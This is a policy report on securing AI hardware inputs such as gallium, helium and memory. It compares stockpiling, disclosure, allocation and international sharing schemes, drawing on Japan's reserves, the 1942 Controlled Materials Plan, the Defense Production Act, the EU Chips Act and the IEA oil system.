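Japan has stockpiled rare metals since 1983. A state body now called the Japan Organization for Metals and Energy Security (JOGMEC) buys and stores most of the reserve. The original target was 60 days of national consumption, with 42 days held by the state and 18 by companies. In 2020 the government began setting a different target for each metal, up to about 180 days for the riskiest. Gallium was added to the programme in 2009, long before China restricted exports of it.

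| | Project Vault | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the materials | Manufacturers | Government, after consulting industry |
| Who pays | Members, with the help of a public loan | Mostly government, with companies holding some stock |
| Who can draw on it | Members, up to what they reserved | Companies that government selects in a shortage |
| What the public knows | Eligible minerals and the total budget | Eligible metals and general targets, but not the stock of each |

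The Japanese system can protect a small company that would never pay VaultCo's fees. It also depends on officials choosing the right metal in the right form, for which they need information from companies. The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 lets ministries ask companies about the production, import and sale of goods and the materials that go into them. Companies must make an effort to answer but face no penalty for refusing. The government can subsidise companies with an approved plan to secure supplies of designated goods, which include chips and critical minerals. Companies have to describe their weaknesses to get the money, so the subsidy partly makes up for the lack of a penalty.

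Japan's state stockpile was little help when China held back rare earths in 2010, because it did not include them. Most factories kept going on their own stocks for the roughly two months the stoppage lasted. The government then committed ¥100 billion (about $1.2 billion) to finding other supplies, recycling, and reducing the amount factories used. In 2011 JOGMEC and the trading house Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian rare-earth producer, in return for long-term deliveries.

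New supply and lower use cut China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports from around 90 per cent to around 60 per cent over the following decade. This was a success, but Japan still depended on China for nearly all its heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium. When China began requiring export licences for these in April 2025, Suzuki stopped making its Swift car for several days, reportedly because it could not get parts containing them. Japan does not publish its stock of each metal, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reserve was too small, held the metals in the wrong form, or was not released.

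### What keeps in storage

The right form depends on what happens to a material on the shelf.

| Input | How well it keeps | What a reserve can do |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium | For years, if sealed against contamination | Hold large stocks |
| Rare earths | Oxides for years; some metals and fine powders react with air | Hold oxides, and rotate alloys and powders |
| Liquid helium | Several weeks before a transport container starts to vent | Move it quickly, or store it as gas |
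| Neon | For years in sealed cylinders | Hold cylinders near chip plants |
| Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography | Often six months to a year, chilled | Rotate small stocks |
| Memory and accelerators | For years, but newer models make them obsolete | Hold spares for existing machines |

Shelf life limits a plant's days of cover, however much it spends. If a plant uses 100 litres of photoresist a month and can keep it for six months, anything it holds beyond 600 litres is wasted, so its stock can never cover more than six months without deliveries. VaultCo's yearly withdrawals address the same problem for materials that deteriorate more slowly. If members replace a quarter of their stock each year, starting with the oldest, nothing stays in the warehouse for more than about four years.

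Helium gas keeps indefinitely under pressure, but it takes up so much room that large reserves are stored underground, in rock that traps it. The US government kept one near Amarillo, Texas, for decades and sold it to the gas company Messer in 2024. The government now has no comparable reserve of its own.

Ore and concentrates usually keep well, but a stockpile of them in Ohio won't help a chipmaker in an emergency if the only refineries able to process them are in China. Refined metal is more useful, though a chip plant may need a higher purity than a magnet factory. An agency should therefore record the grade and location of each stock as well as its weight, and count only material that a plant could use in time.

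### Publishing stock levels

VaultCo does not intend to say how much it plans to buy, because many of its markets are small and a large order could move the price. That is a sensible reason to keep future purchases secret, although Wood Mackenzie argues that the government had already "shown its hand" by announcing the budget, which gave sellers a reason to ask for more. Disclosing how much metal is already in the warehouse cannot raise the price VaultCo paid for it, but sellers may still work out how much VaultCo has left to buy.

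The remaining reason for secrecy is that a government restricting supply could use a published stock figure to work out how long to keep its restrictions in place. But disclosing a large stock, say enough for 300 days, might persuade it not to restrict supply at all.

| | Exact figures | Broad bands | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies planning for a shortage | Know what is left, but may panic as it falls | Know roughly what is left | Have to guess, and may hoard |
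| A government considering a ban | Knows how long to wait | Knows only a wide range | Has to estimate |
| Taxpayers checking the reserve | Can follow every change | Can see large changes | Must rely on auditors |

For most AI inputs, it is probably best to publish stockpile sizes in bands. An agency could report whether combined stocks would last under 30 days, 30 to 90 days, or more than 90 days, always assuming that all imports had stopped. It would need to commit to this before it knew the figures, and keep publishing when they were bad. Where one company holds nearly all the stock, even a band would reveal roughly how much that company holds, so only officials and auditors should see the figure.

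If the published figure fell to a lower band, that could start a rush to buy. Publishing the band every three months, on a fixed date, would make a rush less likely during the first weeks of a cut-off, and the agency would still receive current figures in private. Oil importers can publish far more detail, partly because they have larger stocks and more suppliers to turn to.

The rules for opening a reserve should be public even if its contents are not, since manufacturers cannot plan around a stock they may not receive. Missed deliveries should trigger a release, rather than a formal export ban. Chinese antimony shipments had nearly stopped by October 2024, the month after licensing began, but no ban was in force, so a reserve that required one would have stayed closed.

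## Deciding who gets scarce supplies

Once deliveries have failed and reserves are running down, some buyers have to go without. A government can leave the allocation to prices and contracts, let companies swap supplies under supervision, or rank the orders itself and make suppliers follow the ranking.

| | Price and contracts | Supervised swaps | Government ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed | What the input is worth to each buyer, which the buyer already knows | Stocks, weekly use, grades and delivery dates at a few companies | Total supply, every large user's needs, and how much each use matters |
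| Time to start | None | Days, if an agreement already exists | Months, unless the forms and staff are ready |
| Who loses out | Buyers without money or long contracts | Companies when nobody has a surplus | Users whom officials overlook |

Selling scarce memory to the highest bidder would protect some small buyers. If a $5,000 heart monitor contains $20 of memory, its maker could pay ten times the usual price and add only $180 to the cost. A cloud company filling a data centre could not afford that, so the monitor maker should win an auction. But much of the memory is never auctioned because it is already promised under long contracts. Makers of cheap phones would lose even in an auction, since memory is a large part of their costs.

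Officials need little information to arrange a swap. Suppose a plant has five days of gas left and a shipment due in 20 days. A similar plant with 60 days of gas could lend it 15 days' supply and still have 45. Officials can arrange this without judging whose chips matter more, but it works only while some plant has gas to spare.

Government ranking can get supplies to users who have neither money nor anything to trade. It is also the hardest method to run, as the United States found in 1942.

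### The Controlled Materials Plan

Early in the Second World War, American officials put priority ratings on military orders, and mills had to fill the higher-rated orders first. The ratings did not limit how much metal buyers could claim at each rank. Each military service wanted the top rating for its own orders. When too many orders carried the A-1 rating, officials added AA and AAA above it. If a mill can make 100 tonnes of steel plate a month and has top-rated orders for 150, it cannot use the ratings to choose which 50 tonnes to leave out.

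In the summer and autumn of 1942, scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines stopped briefly because materials had not arrived, according to *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history of the war economy. By then, the War Production Board, the civilian agency in charge of industrial production, had asked manufacturers to apply to it directly for their metal each quarter. The board received a mass of applications but could not easily tell which tank or ship a company's steel would end up in. TIME blamed the scheme's failure on red tape.

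Ferdinand Eberstadt, the board's new master planner, produced a replacement in six weeks. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) covered steel, copper and aluminium in listed shapes. It worked in six steps:

1. A manufacturer with a war contract drew up a bill of materials, which listed how much of each metal went into one unit of its product.
2. It sent the bill to the agency that had ordered the goods. Each agency added up what its contractors needed for the quarter and submitted the total to the board.
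3. The board's metal specialists estimated how much the mills could supply.
4. A committee of the board compared the two, cut the agencies' programmes to fit, and gave each agency an allotment of each metal.
5. The agency divided its allotment among its main contractors and approved production schedules to match.
6. Each contractor passed part of its allotment to its subcontractors, who did the same for theirs. Orders to the mills carried an allotment number.

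According to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943), there were 14 of these "claimant agencies", including the War and Navy Departments and an office for civilian supply. Nobody could pass on more of an allotment than they had received. Makers of standard parts such as bearings, which went into many products, got their metal directly from the board.

The plan also kept the supply of each metal in proportion to what could be built. Suppose the army wants 1,000 tanks, each containing 30 tonnes of steel and half a tonne of copper, but there is steel for only 800. The army then needs 400 tonnes of copper instead of 500, and the board can give the other 100 tonnes to someone else. Under the ratings, the tank maker could have bought all 500 tonnes and left the extra 100 in a warehouse.

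Asking for data with every request made it harder to exaggerate. Officials could check a request by multiplying the metal in one tank by the number of tanks on order, or by comparing two companies that made the same model. Agencies had a reason to check, because letting one contractor inflate its needs left less metal for their other contractors. Agencies could still exaggerate how many tanks they needed, and the committee had to settle that by argument.

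The figures were rough, too. According to a January 1943 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, nobody had yet worked out how to get the necessary facts about requirements. One option in the article was to use the mills' order books, but these would have counted every inflated order.

*Full Tide of War* credits the wartime controls as a whole with "extraordinary success". But it is the government's account of its own work, and new mills were also adding to supply, so it is hard to say how much the Controlled Materials Plan contributed. The board published the plan in November 1942, but it took effect only partly in April 1943 and fully in July. A chip plant short of helium could not wait eight months for a similar plan to take effect.

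A similar plan for AI accelerators would be simpler in one way, because a few companies buy most of the scarce parts. A cloud company with enough packaging for 100,000 accelerators could not justify claiming memory for 150,000. But officials would need to know much more about each product, because a memory stack may suit only certain accelerators, while steel plate can go into a ship or a tank.

The wartime oil programme shows how an office with data but no authority must rely on other agencies to act. In May 1941 President Roosevelt appointed a Petroleum Coordinator to collect figures on oil and make recommendations. If the coordinator thought needless drilling was using up steel, he could advise another agency to stop it but could not give the order himself. After repeated disputes over prices and transport, he proposed in August 1942 that he be given more power. Agreement on a weaker version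 of the proposal took until December.

### Masks and gloves in 2020

In March 2020 American hospitals were running out of protective equipment, much of which came from Asia. Through Project Airbridge, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) offered free air freight to big medical distributors such as McKesson, Cardinal Health and Medline. In return, the distributors sold half of each planeload to customers in the areas that FEMA considered worst hit and the rest to their usual customers. They also shared data on their stocks and shipments with the government. The scheme ran 249 flights before it ended in June.

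The distributors competed with each other, so they needed legal protection to cooperate. In early April the Justice Department told them in a letter that it would not challenge their joint work. They relied on that letter for their most urgent work, because the formal voluntary agreement did not take effect until August. Its first detailed plan, for protective equipment, followed in December.

In 2021 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees FEMA, reported that FEMA's system for processing equipment requests contained unreliable data, so officials could not be confident that they were sending masks to the right places. The Government Accountability Office had found in 2020 that some states struggled to track their own requests.

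The inspector general judged FEMA's process for allocating ventilators adequate but found no similar process for protective equipment. Ventilators are easier to count than gloves, and a state that wanted them had to report how many it already had, along with figures on its hospital beds. Officials in 1943 had similarly asked for evidence of need before they released supplies.

The distributors' data could show where masks were going, but not how many a hospital had in stock or how fast it was using them. A hospital that received 10,000 masks might already have had a month's supply.

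The airlift supplied little of the scarcest item, N95 masks, which fit closely and filter out fine particles. By early May, it had brought in fewer than a million of them, while ordinary federal purchases had secured about 85 million. The airlift did get gloves and gowns to the country in days rather than the weeks that shipping by sea would have taken. The government published little about who received these supplies, so it is unknown whether sending half of them to the worst-hit areas kept any hospital from running out.

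### Priority orders in the United States

Section 101 of the Defense Production Act still allows priority ratings, which require a company to accept an order and fill it before others. The President, or an agency acting for the President, can impose a rating after judging that the order promotes national defence. The President can control how a material is distributed across the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian buyers. Section 101 is among the provisions due to expire on 11 December.

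There are now two ratings, DO and the higher DX. A company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. If it accepts, it must put the same rating on its own orders for the parts it needs, and customers cannot sue it for the resulting delays. The Pentagon places about 300,000 rated orders a year, so ratings routinely apply to chips for military equipment.

No public record shows the government using the ratings to redirect commercial chips, either in 2021 or during the current memory shortage. Officials have considered using an emergency law to pressure Nvidia in a dispute over its chief executive. One said the law could force the company to shift production, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*.

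Priority orders could soon also affect power equipment. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a rule due for publication on 4 December, sets out how the department will issue rated orders and allocate materials. The rule copies the Energy Department's existing rules for energy. If the Interior Department used it to speed up an energy project, a data centre waiting for the same kind of transformer could have to wait longer.

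Today's ratings have the same flaw as those of 1942, because they rank orders without limiting the total. This causes little trouble while the armed forces need only a small share of the world's chips. But if a president declared AI data centres essential to national defence, rated orders for memory could easily exceed what the factories can make. The government would then need something like the Controlled Materials Plan, and it does not have the data to run one.

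A rating also cannot shorten the roughly four months it takes to make an accelerator. It would be hard to enforce in Taiwan, as would a demand for data.

### The EU's crisis stage

The EU Chips Act of 2023 sets a much higher bar for intervention. Freshfields' *When Chips Run Short* (2026) explains that the EU can activate the Act's crisis stage only if serious disruption is causing significant shortages of chips or the materials for them, and those shortages prevent the supply or repair of essential products to the point of seriously harming critical sectors. The European Commission must present evidence of this, and the member states then vote by qualified majority on whether to activate the crisis stage.

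The critical sectors include energy, health, defence and digital infrastructure. Carmaking is not on the list, although carmakers' troubles in 2021 helped inspire the law. AI companies might qualify in part, because related EU law counts cloud and data-centre providers as digital infrastructure.

Activation lets the Commission demand information about capacity and disruptions from chip companies, buy chips on behalf of several countries, and require some plants to put an order first. Those plants accepted this duty in return for special status or public money. A plant that disobeys a priority order can face a penalty of up to 1.5 per cent of its daily turnover for each working day, or up to €150,000 a day for a company with sales of €3.65 billion a year. Paying the penalty could be worthwhile if a bigger customer offered enough for the same chips.

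| | US section 101 | EU crisis stage |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A judgement that an order promotes national defence | Evidence of serious harm to critical sectors, then a vote |
| Who must obey | Any company within reach of US courts | Plants with special status or certain public aid |
| Who can benefit | Defence, energy and other approved programmes | Critical sectors and their suppliers |
| Use for chips | Routine for military orders | None |

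The EU has never activated the crisis stage, even when China blocked exports from Nexperia in 2025. The European Court of Auditors (2025) found that the crisis mechanisms could not yet be deployed, and the plants that would have to take priority orders will not be operating until 2028. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Governments’ role in the global semiconductor value chain #3* assessed the proposed tools separately for each level of the supply chain. Separate assessment matters because a European plant could give a wafer priority and still have to send it to Asia for packaging.

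The Commission would also have trouble deciding whose order should go first. *The European Chips Act* (Lotito, 2026), a review for the European Parliament, notes that monitoring still focuses on manufacturers and customs data, and that there is only scattered information on materials, distributors and final users. A survey of industrial chip users for the Commission's evaluation received seven responses.

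The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0*, a replacement law proposed in June 2026, would let the Commission demand answers from companies earlier, after an alert but before a crisis. Companies could be fined up to €300,000 for wrong or misleading answers. The proposal also plans a platform where companies would pool information to build a model of the supply chain. Companies that join would not have to answer individual requests. This incentive may be too generous, because the platform is meant to hold only aggregated data that is not commercially sensitive, so a chipmaker could join and never have to reveal its own stocks of neon. The Commission plans to write down who does what in a crisis, but not until the second quarter of 2027.

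### Leaving shortages to business

Some critics would rather governments used these powers less. Chip shortages and gluts are normal in an industry where plants are expensive and demand changes quickly, and Ford argues in *An Insurance Policy for Dependence of US Supply Chains on Foreign Providers* that businesses should remain largely responsible for managing them. Carmakers cut their chip orders in spring 2020, electronics companies took the capacity, and the carmakers had to wait when their sales recovered. Diverting chips to them would have penalised the electronics companies for forecasting demand better. According to the paper, some pickup trucks would still have gone without window-control chips if the United States had made every chip itself.

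Grabow (2026) objects to the law more broadly in *The Defense Production Act*. He argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence until the Act became a general tool for helping favoured industries. Companies that want priority will lobby any official who can grant it.

The memory shortage has divided industry on this question. In June 2026 a coalition of industries asked the Trump administration for urgent action on the shortage, which threatened to raise prices for cars, medical equipment and telecommunications (Uko, 2026, *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action*). A month later the chip industry group SEMI warned officials that steering prices or capacity would make the shortage worse, and asked for tax breaks and freedom to sign long contracts (Constantin, 2026, *Chip industry warns US against memory market meddling*).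 SEMI's members gain from high prices, but its warning about capacity is reasonable, because a manufacturer that expects officials to hold down its prices or redirect its output has less reason to build another plant.

That argument is weaker against a small, temporary priority for essential users. If makers of medical devices needed 1 per cent of the world's memory, putting them first would reduce everyone else's supply by about 1 per cent and hardly change the return on a new factory.

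The case for intervening is strongest when a government has caused the shortage. In an ordinary shortage, high prices encourage companies to produce more. When China bans gallium exports, its refiners cannot supply foreign buyers at any price, and producers elsewhere need time to build capacity. A ministry that licenses each shipment also chooses which foreign companies get supplies. If the importing country's government does not intervene, that ministry decides which of its companies get priority. Ford accepts the distinction between ordinary shortages and those caused by governments, and wants government to insure against foreign disruption or manipulation, partly by pooling information and holding stocks.

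The cause of a shortage is not always clear. Ford blames the 2021 chip shortage mainly on poor planning and a surge in demand, but also notes that Huawei and other Chinese companies had stockpiled chips because they expected more US sanctions. If an agency waits for proof of a political cause before it acts, its response could be long delayed.

Companies may also hold less stock if they expect the government to rescue them. The European rules deal with this by limiting priority orders to users who could not avert the shortage through their own precautions. The United States could adopt the same condition by asking applicants for their stock records from before the shortage. A company that had kept 60 days of gallium and used it up would then have a better claim than one that had kept none.

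## Sharing information and stocks between countries

A chip plant in Ohio that runs out of gallium can't draw on a stockpile in Osaka unless the US and Japanese governments have agreed to share. To plan for sharing, each government also needs to know roughly what the other holds. Oil-importing countries have had such an agreement since 1974, and governments are now trying to build something similar for minerals and chips.

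### How oil importers share

In October 1973, Arab producers cut their output and stopped selling oil to the United States and the Netherlands, which had supported Israel in that month's war. The embargo hurt these two countries less than planned, because oil companies sent them non-Arab oil and sent Arab oil to other customers. But importers bid against each other for cargoes, and by January the price had roughly quadrupled. In November 1974, 16 importing countries signed the founding treaty of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which now has 32 members.

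Each member must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports in the previous year. A country with net imports of 600,000 barrels a day needs 54 million barrels. Net exporters such as Canada are exempt. A government can own the oil itself or make companies hold it. To release the companies' oil, the government lowers the required minimum, and the companies can then sell the difference.

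Governments collect figures on oil production, trade and stocks from companies every month and send national totals to the International Energy Agency. In an emergency or a drill, large oil companies also report to the agency directly. They have a permanent seat on its Industry Advisory Board, which helps plan for emergencies. US law has given American companies an antitrust defence for this work since 1975.

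The treaty also has a formula for sharing the oil itself when the group loses at least 7 per cent of its supply. In the example below, two members, A and B, each normally use 100 units of oil a day, import all of it and have equal reserve duties. A loses 30 units of imports and B loses none.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Imports still arriving | 70 | 100 |
| Permitted use | 90 | 90 |
| Taken from own reserve | 5 | 5 |
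| Share of imports under the formula | 85 | 85 |
| Transfer between them | Receives 15 | Gives 15 |

A and B have lost 15 per cent of their joint supply, and members must cut their use by a tenth after any loss of 12 per cent or more. They are still 10 units short after the cut, so each takes 5 units from its reserves. B then passes 15 units to A, which gives each country 90 to use.

Members have never used the formula. It needs only a few figures from each country, but it requires B to give up oil it has already bought. Since the 1980s, members have preferred to release stocks at the same time and let the market determine where the oil goes.

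### What the releases did to prices

Members have released oil together six times.

| Decision | Cause | Volume agreed | Crude price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Gulf War | 2.5 million barrels a day, including savings in use | Fell by about a third in a day |
| September 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 60 million barrels | Fell by about 5% within days |
| June 2011 | War in Libya | 60 million barrels | Fell by 6% in a day, then recovered within weeks |
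| March 2022 | Invasion of Ukraine | 62.7 million barrels | Rose by about 7% in a day |
| April 2022 | Invasion of Ukraine | 120 million barrels | Fell by about 10% around the decision |
| March 2026 | Iran war | 400 million barrels | Stayed above $100 a barrel |

The 2026 release of 400 million barrels was more than twice the previous record of 182.7 million, the total for the two releases of 2022, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counts as one. It was still small compared with the supply lost. About 20 million barrels a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz in 2025, and exports then fell to less than a tenth of their pre-war level (IEA, 2026). At a loss of 18 million barrels a day, the release would last 22 days. Members' entire emergency stocks of 1.8 billion barrels would last 100 days, if members could pump the oil out that fast.

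Countries then pledged slightly more than they had agreed. Their pledges came to 426 million barrels, including 172 million from the United States and 80 million from Japan, according to a breakdown by the IEA (2026). About 280 million were to come from public stocks, 119 million from stocks that companies must hold, and the remaining 28 million or so from extra production in countries such as Canada. Asian and Pacific members could start at once, while those in Europe and the Americas needed until the end of March, according to an update from the IEA (2026).

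The IEA's director, Fatih Birol, said that the decision to release oil stocks had calmed markets, although oil was still trading above $100 (ARY News' *IEA could release more oil stocks if needed, agency chief says*). He could be right, because nobody knows what the price would have been without the release. The sharp fall in oil prices in 1991 is also weak evidence that releases work, because the first air raids on Iraq had just gone well and traders stopped fearing for Saudi oilfields. In 2022 the US Treasury estimated that releases by the United States and its partners had cut petrol prices by 17 to 42 cents a gallon. The range is plausible, but the Treasury was assessing its own government's policy.

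Joint releases probably lower prices for a few weeks or months, and how much depends on the size of the release relative to the loss traders expect. They cannot replace a closed shipping route for long. The IEA said in March that reopening the strait mattered more than the oil it was releasing.

### Where the comparison with oil fails

Governments can release oil from their stocks without working out who needs it, because traders can see from daily prices where oil is scarcest and send cargoes there. If an American refiner uses stockpiled oil from a cavern in Texas instead of buying a cargo from West Africa, that cargo can go to a German refinery. Refineries prefer certain grades of crude but can usually adapt to others.

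| | Oil | Gallium | High-bandwidth memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching supplier | Usually possible | Possible if the purity is right | Needs testing with each accelerator |
| Prices | Public and updated daily | Mostly private | Mostly private |
| Main producers | Dozens of countries | China | Three companies |

The United States Studies Centre (2026) in Sydney points out that gallium and rare earths are mostly sold under private contracts. Traders also blend material and move it through several countries, which hides where it came from. An agency that released gallium in an emergency could not rely on a market to get it to the right plant. It would need to know which plants were short, what purity they required and whether they had tested metal from the stockpile's supplier. Governments therefore need far more company data to manage a reserve of AI inputs than to manage an oil reserve,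 although they have much less of it at the start.

A government that restricts supply can also try to control what happens to its metal after it is sold. When China banned sales of gallium to the United States in December 2024, it threatened legal action against anyone abroad who passed Chinese gallium on to American buyers. If Japan had sent the Ohio plant Chinese metal from its reserve, it would have risked its companies' licences. Arab oil producers also tried to police their embargo in 1973, but it is easier to swap one country's crude for another's than to swap Chinese gallium for gallium from elsewhere.

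Minerals such as gallium would cost much less to stockpile than oil. The world produced roughly 760 tonnes of raw gallium in 2024, so 90 days' supply for every user would weigh about 190 tonnes. Even at $1,500 a kilogram, that would cost less than $300 million, while the oil in the IEA's emergency stocks is worth around $180 billion at $100 a barrel. The main obstacles to a joint gallium reserve are finding metal to buy and agreeing who may use it.

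### What the newer arrangements require

Several groups of governments now say they will cooperate on AI inputs or the minerals in them. Few have accepted any duty to share.

| Arrangement | Legal force | What members must share | Role of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA oil system | Binding | Monthly data, and oil in a severe shortage | Permanent advisory board |
| Indo-Pacific supply chain agreement | Binding, without penalties | Lists of critical sectors and goods | Governments consult them |
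| Pax Silica | Statement of intent | Nothing | General mention |
| FORGE | Statement of intent | Nothing specified | Partners in investment projects |
| G7 minerals alliance | Expressly non-binding | Nothing; alerts are planned | Dialogue "as necessary" |
| IEA minerals programme | Voluntary | Nothing | Consulted by the agency |

The Indo-Pacific Economic Framework's supply chain agreement, in force since February 2024, comes closest to a real duty to share. Its 14 signatories include the United States, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia. Each party has to tell the others which sectors and goods it considers critical. A party facing a disruption can call an emergency meeting of the agreement's Crisis Response Network to ask for information or help finding suppliers. The meeting should take place within 15 days, but a chip plant with five days of gas would have stopped well before day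 15. Governments may also withhold confidential data, and they don't have to keep stocks or share them.

#### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led group that covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the American think tank ITIF. The European Commission announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that the EU had joined in June.

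In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members "encourage", "believe" and "seek", but they do not promise to provide data, stocks or deliveries. The declaration uses "trusted information networks" to mean cables, communication systems and data centres, rather than arrangements for sharing information. It describes companies as a source of money and industrial strength but gives them no seat on any body.

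Ten members went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. They included Japan, South Korea, India and Qatar, but not the EU or the Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and infrastructure, and five proposed working groups, including one on supply chain cooperation. The declaration also lists the unauthorised exposure of data from ports and logistics systems as a danger. The members have so far been clearer about protecting supply data than about sharing it.

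The group's most concrete plan for collecting data concerns cargo passing through Panama. Under a scheme called Pax Pass, approved shippers of AI goods would get faster processing, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), from the small news site Bureaucracy Times, describes a related State Department offer of up to $50 million for software that would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records. As of mid-November, the site could not confirm that anyone had won the money.

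Faster clearance is a sensible reward for sharing data, and more than respondents to the 2021 chip survey received. But the scheme would track only goods moving through Panama, not the stocks left at any plant.

#### FORGE

The price bloc that the United States wants to build around the Pentagon's metals model is part of the Forum on Resource Geostrategic Engagement (FORGE). The Trump administration launched FORGE in February 2026, at a meeting attended by 55 foreign delegations, to replace an earlier minerals partnership. South Korea was to chair it until June, according to Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck's *Project Vault and FORGE Signal Next Phase of U.S. Critical Minerals Policy* (2026). The law firm Steptoe says the meeting reportedly centred on a non-binding draft agreement to fund mineral projects.

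In July the partners set up two working groups. One looks for investment projects and works with industry. The other coordinates policy, and its tasks include "facilitating information sharing" (Shokravi, Weiss and Spiller, 2026, *Renewed Efforts at Multilateralism in the Critical Minerals Sector*), but this wording does not commit anyone to report specific information.

FORGE may need data more than its members have admitted. Its members plan minimum prices for minerals, but a government could quietly let its producers sell below the minimum to win customers. Shokravi and colleagues argue that the bloc would need monitoring and penalties to prevent this, though they doubt that anyone could easily penalize sovereign states. Monitoring prices would mean collecting details of actual sales. The United States is also discussing a binding minerals trade agreement with the EU and Japan. That agreement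 would be a natural place for a reporting duty, which should cover stocks as well as prices.

#### The G7 and the IEA's minerals programme

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met in France in June 2026 and promised to expand stockpiles of critical minerals "where appropriate". Their declaration (G7, 2026) sets no quantity, deadline or list of minerals for these stocks, though the leaders want to reduce dependence on any single outside supplier of rare earths and magnets to under 60 per cent by 2030.

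The declaration's most useful promise is to set up a joint mechanism, with the IEA's help, for sharing data and alerts about coming disruptions "when necessary". Members will also compare how they buy and release stocks, drawing on the IEA's Critical Minerals Security Programme and Japan's experience. The IEA programme can offer analysis and a place for governments to meet, but it cannot order a release of gallium because the 90-day stockholding rule covers only oil.

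A new alliance is to carry out this work. Under its terms (G7, 2026), senior officials will meet at least every three months, supported by a technical office that cannot make decisions. They may exchange information about future purchases, market stress and disruptions. Governments will hold a dialogue with companies when they think it necessary. The French presidency brought mining companies, banks and industry groups together in Paris a week before the summit, where they issued a statement (G7 Research Group, 2026), but a one-day meeting does not give officials a company contact to call on when a shipment fails to arrive.

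Canada and Germany have started mapping their mineral supply chains together, according to the German government's *Joint statement by the leaders of Canada and Germany on critical minerals* (2026). Two governments can agree on definitions and confidentiality rules faster than 25 can, so they may produce usable data sooner than the larger groups. Other governments have made looser commitments. A declaration by the Future of Investment and Trade Partnership (FITP), a group of smaller trading economies, calls for real-time information sharing in a disruption "where possible".

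### Proposals for joint reserves and shared intelligence

Holly Rooper and Dan Giamo want Congress to push the United States towards a permanent system of coordinated mineral reserves. In the Climate Leadership Council's *International Coordination of Critical Mineral Reserves* (2026), they suggest an international board to coordinate members' reserves, with rules on participation, targets and transparency. An American industry panel would advise the US representatives. Rooper and Giamo argue that joint reserves would be cheaper than separate ones and would make coercion less effective, because one hostile act could not exhaust them.

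Whether a joint reserve is cheaper for countries than separate ones depends on how likely they are to lose supply at the same time. For example, four countries might each use 10 tonnes of a metal a month and have a 10 per cent chance in any year of losing all supply for six months. Acting alone, each would need 60 tonnes to cover a cut-off, or 240 tonnes in total. If the cut-offs are independent, two or more countries will lose supply in the same year only about 5 per cent of the time, so a shared stock of 60 tonnes would be enough in about 95 per cent of years, and 120 tonnes in more than 99 per cent.

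If one exporter cuts off all four countries at once, sharing does not reduce the 240 tonnes they need. The proposal works best against the kind of pressure China put on Japan alone in 2010, and is much less effective against a closed strait or a licensing rule that covers every foreign buyer. Even a targeted ban could spread, because the exporter might punish countries that helped the victim. A board would have to agree in advance that members will keep sharing if that happens.

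The United States Studies Centre proposes that the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) start with information instead, by creating a "fusion centre" where analysts would combine public and private data on one or two minerals. The proposal is modelled on maritime centres in India, Singapore and Vanuatu, which combine commercial shipping data, satellite and radar images, and reports from national authorities. Apart from staff, the costs would be small, and South Korea, Canada and others could join later.

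This is the easier proposal to carry out, and it would be useful for tracing trade and foreign ownership. But the maritime comparison makes it look easier than it is. Radar can detect a ship without its owner's cooperation, whereas the centre would need companies to report their stocks, because satellites cannot count the gallium in a warehouse. The proposal acknowledges the commercial risks to companies but does not explain why they would accept them. A trial with gallium could test the proposal cheaply. If, after six months, the centre's analysts could not estimate how many days the four countries' combined stocks would last, adding more minerals would not help.

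### Why allies hold back

The United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India have all announced or started reserves, and Rooper and Giamo warn that they could compete for the same metal. The problem is worst in small markets. Suppose producers outside China can make 100 tonnes of a metal a year and factories use 90. If five governments each try to buy 10 tonnes in the same year, they will compete for the 10 spare tonnes, and factories will pay more too. If they took turns, all five could fill their reserves in five years without taking any metal from factories.

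To take turns, governments have to tell each other what they plan to buy. The G7 terms allow this, and these plans may be the most valuable information members could exchange in the near future. Traders could also profit from them, so governments should share them only among a few purchasing officials and keep them out of any wider data platform.

Free riding is another reason for governments to hold back. When IEA members release oil, the price falls for everyone, including countries that paid for no stocks. The 90-day rule exists partly to make members contribute, but the agency cannot fine a country that ignores it, and Australia held less than 90 days' worth for more than a decade. A mineral reserve can limit free riding more easily because it delivers metal to a particular buyer and can turn away companies from countries that did not contribute. Information is harder to withhold from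 free riders, because a government could read its partners' alerts and issue none of its own, unless members receive detailed figures only for the minerals on which they report.

American policy gives partners further reasons for caution. US officials want chip plants to move from Taiwan to the United States, and tariffs put pressure on companies that don't invest there. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) says this approach has damaged Taiwanese trust. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) points out that Washington asks its partners to coordinate export controls while allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China for a 25 per cent fee.

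The National reports that in June, the month of the summit, the US Commerce Department made the AI company Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models. A State Department representative saw no contradiction between protecting technology and working with partners. But if partner governments share their figures, Washington could use them in export controls or a trade dispute, a risk that companies answering American surveys also face. An international secretariat could hold the figures instead and pass on only totals, much as the IEA does for oil.

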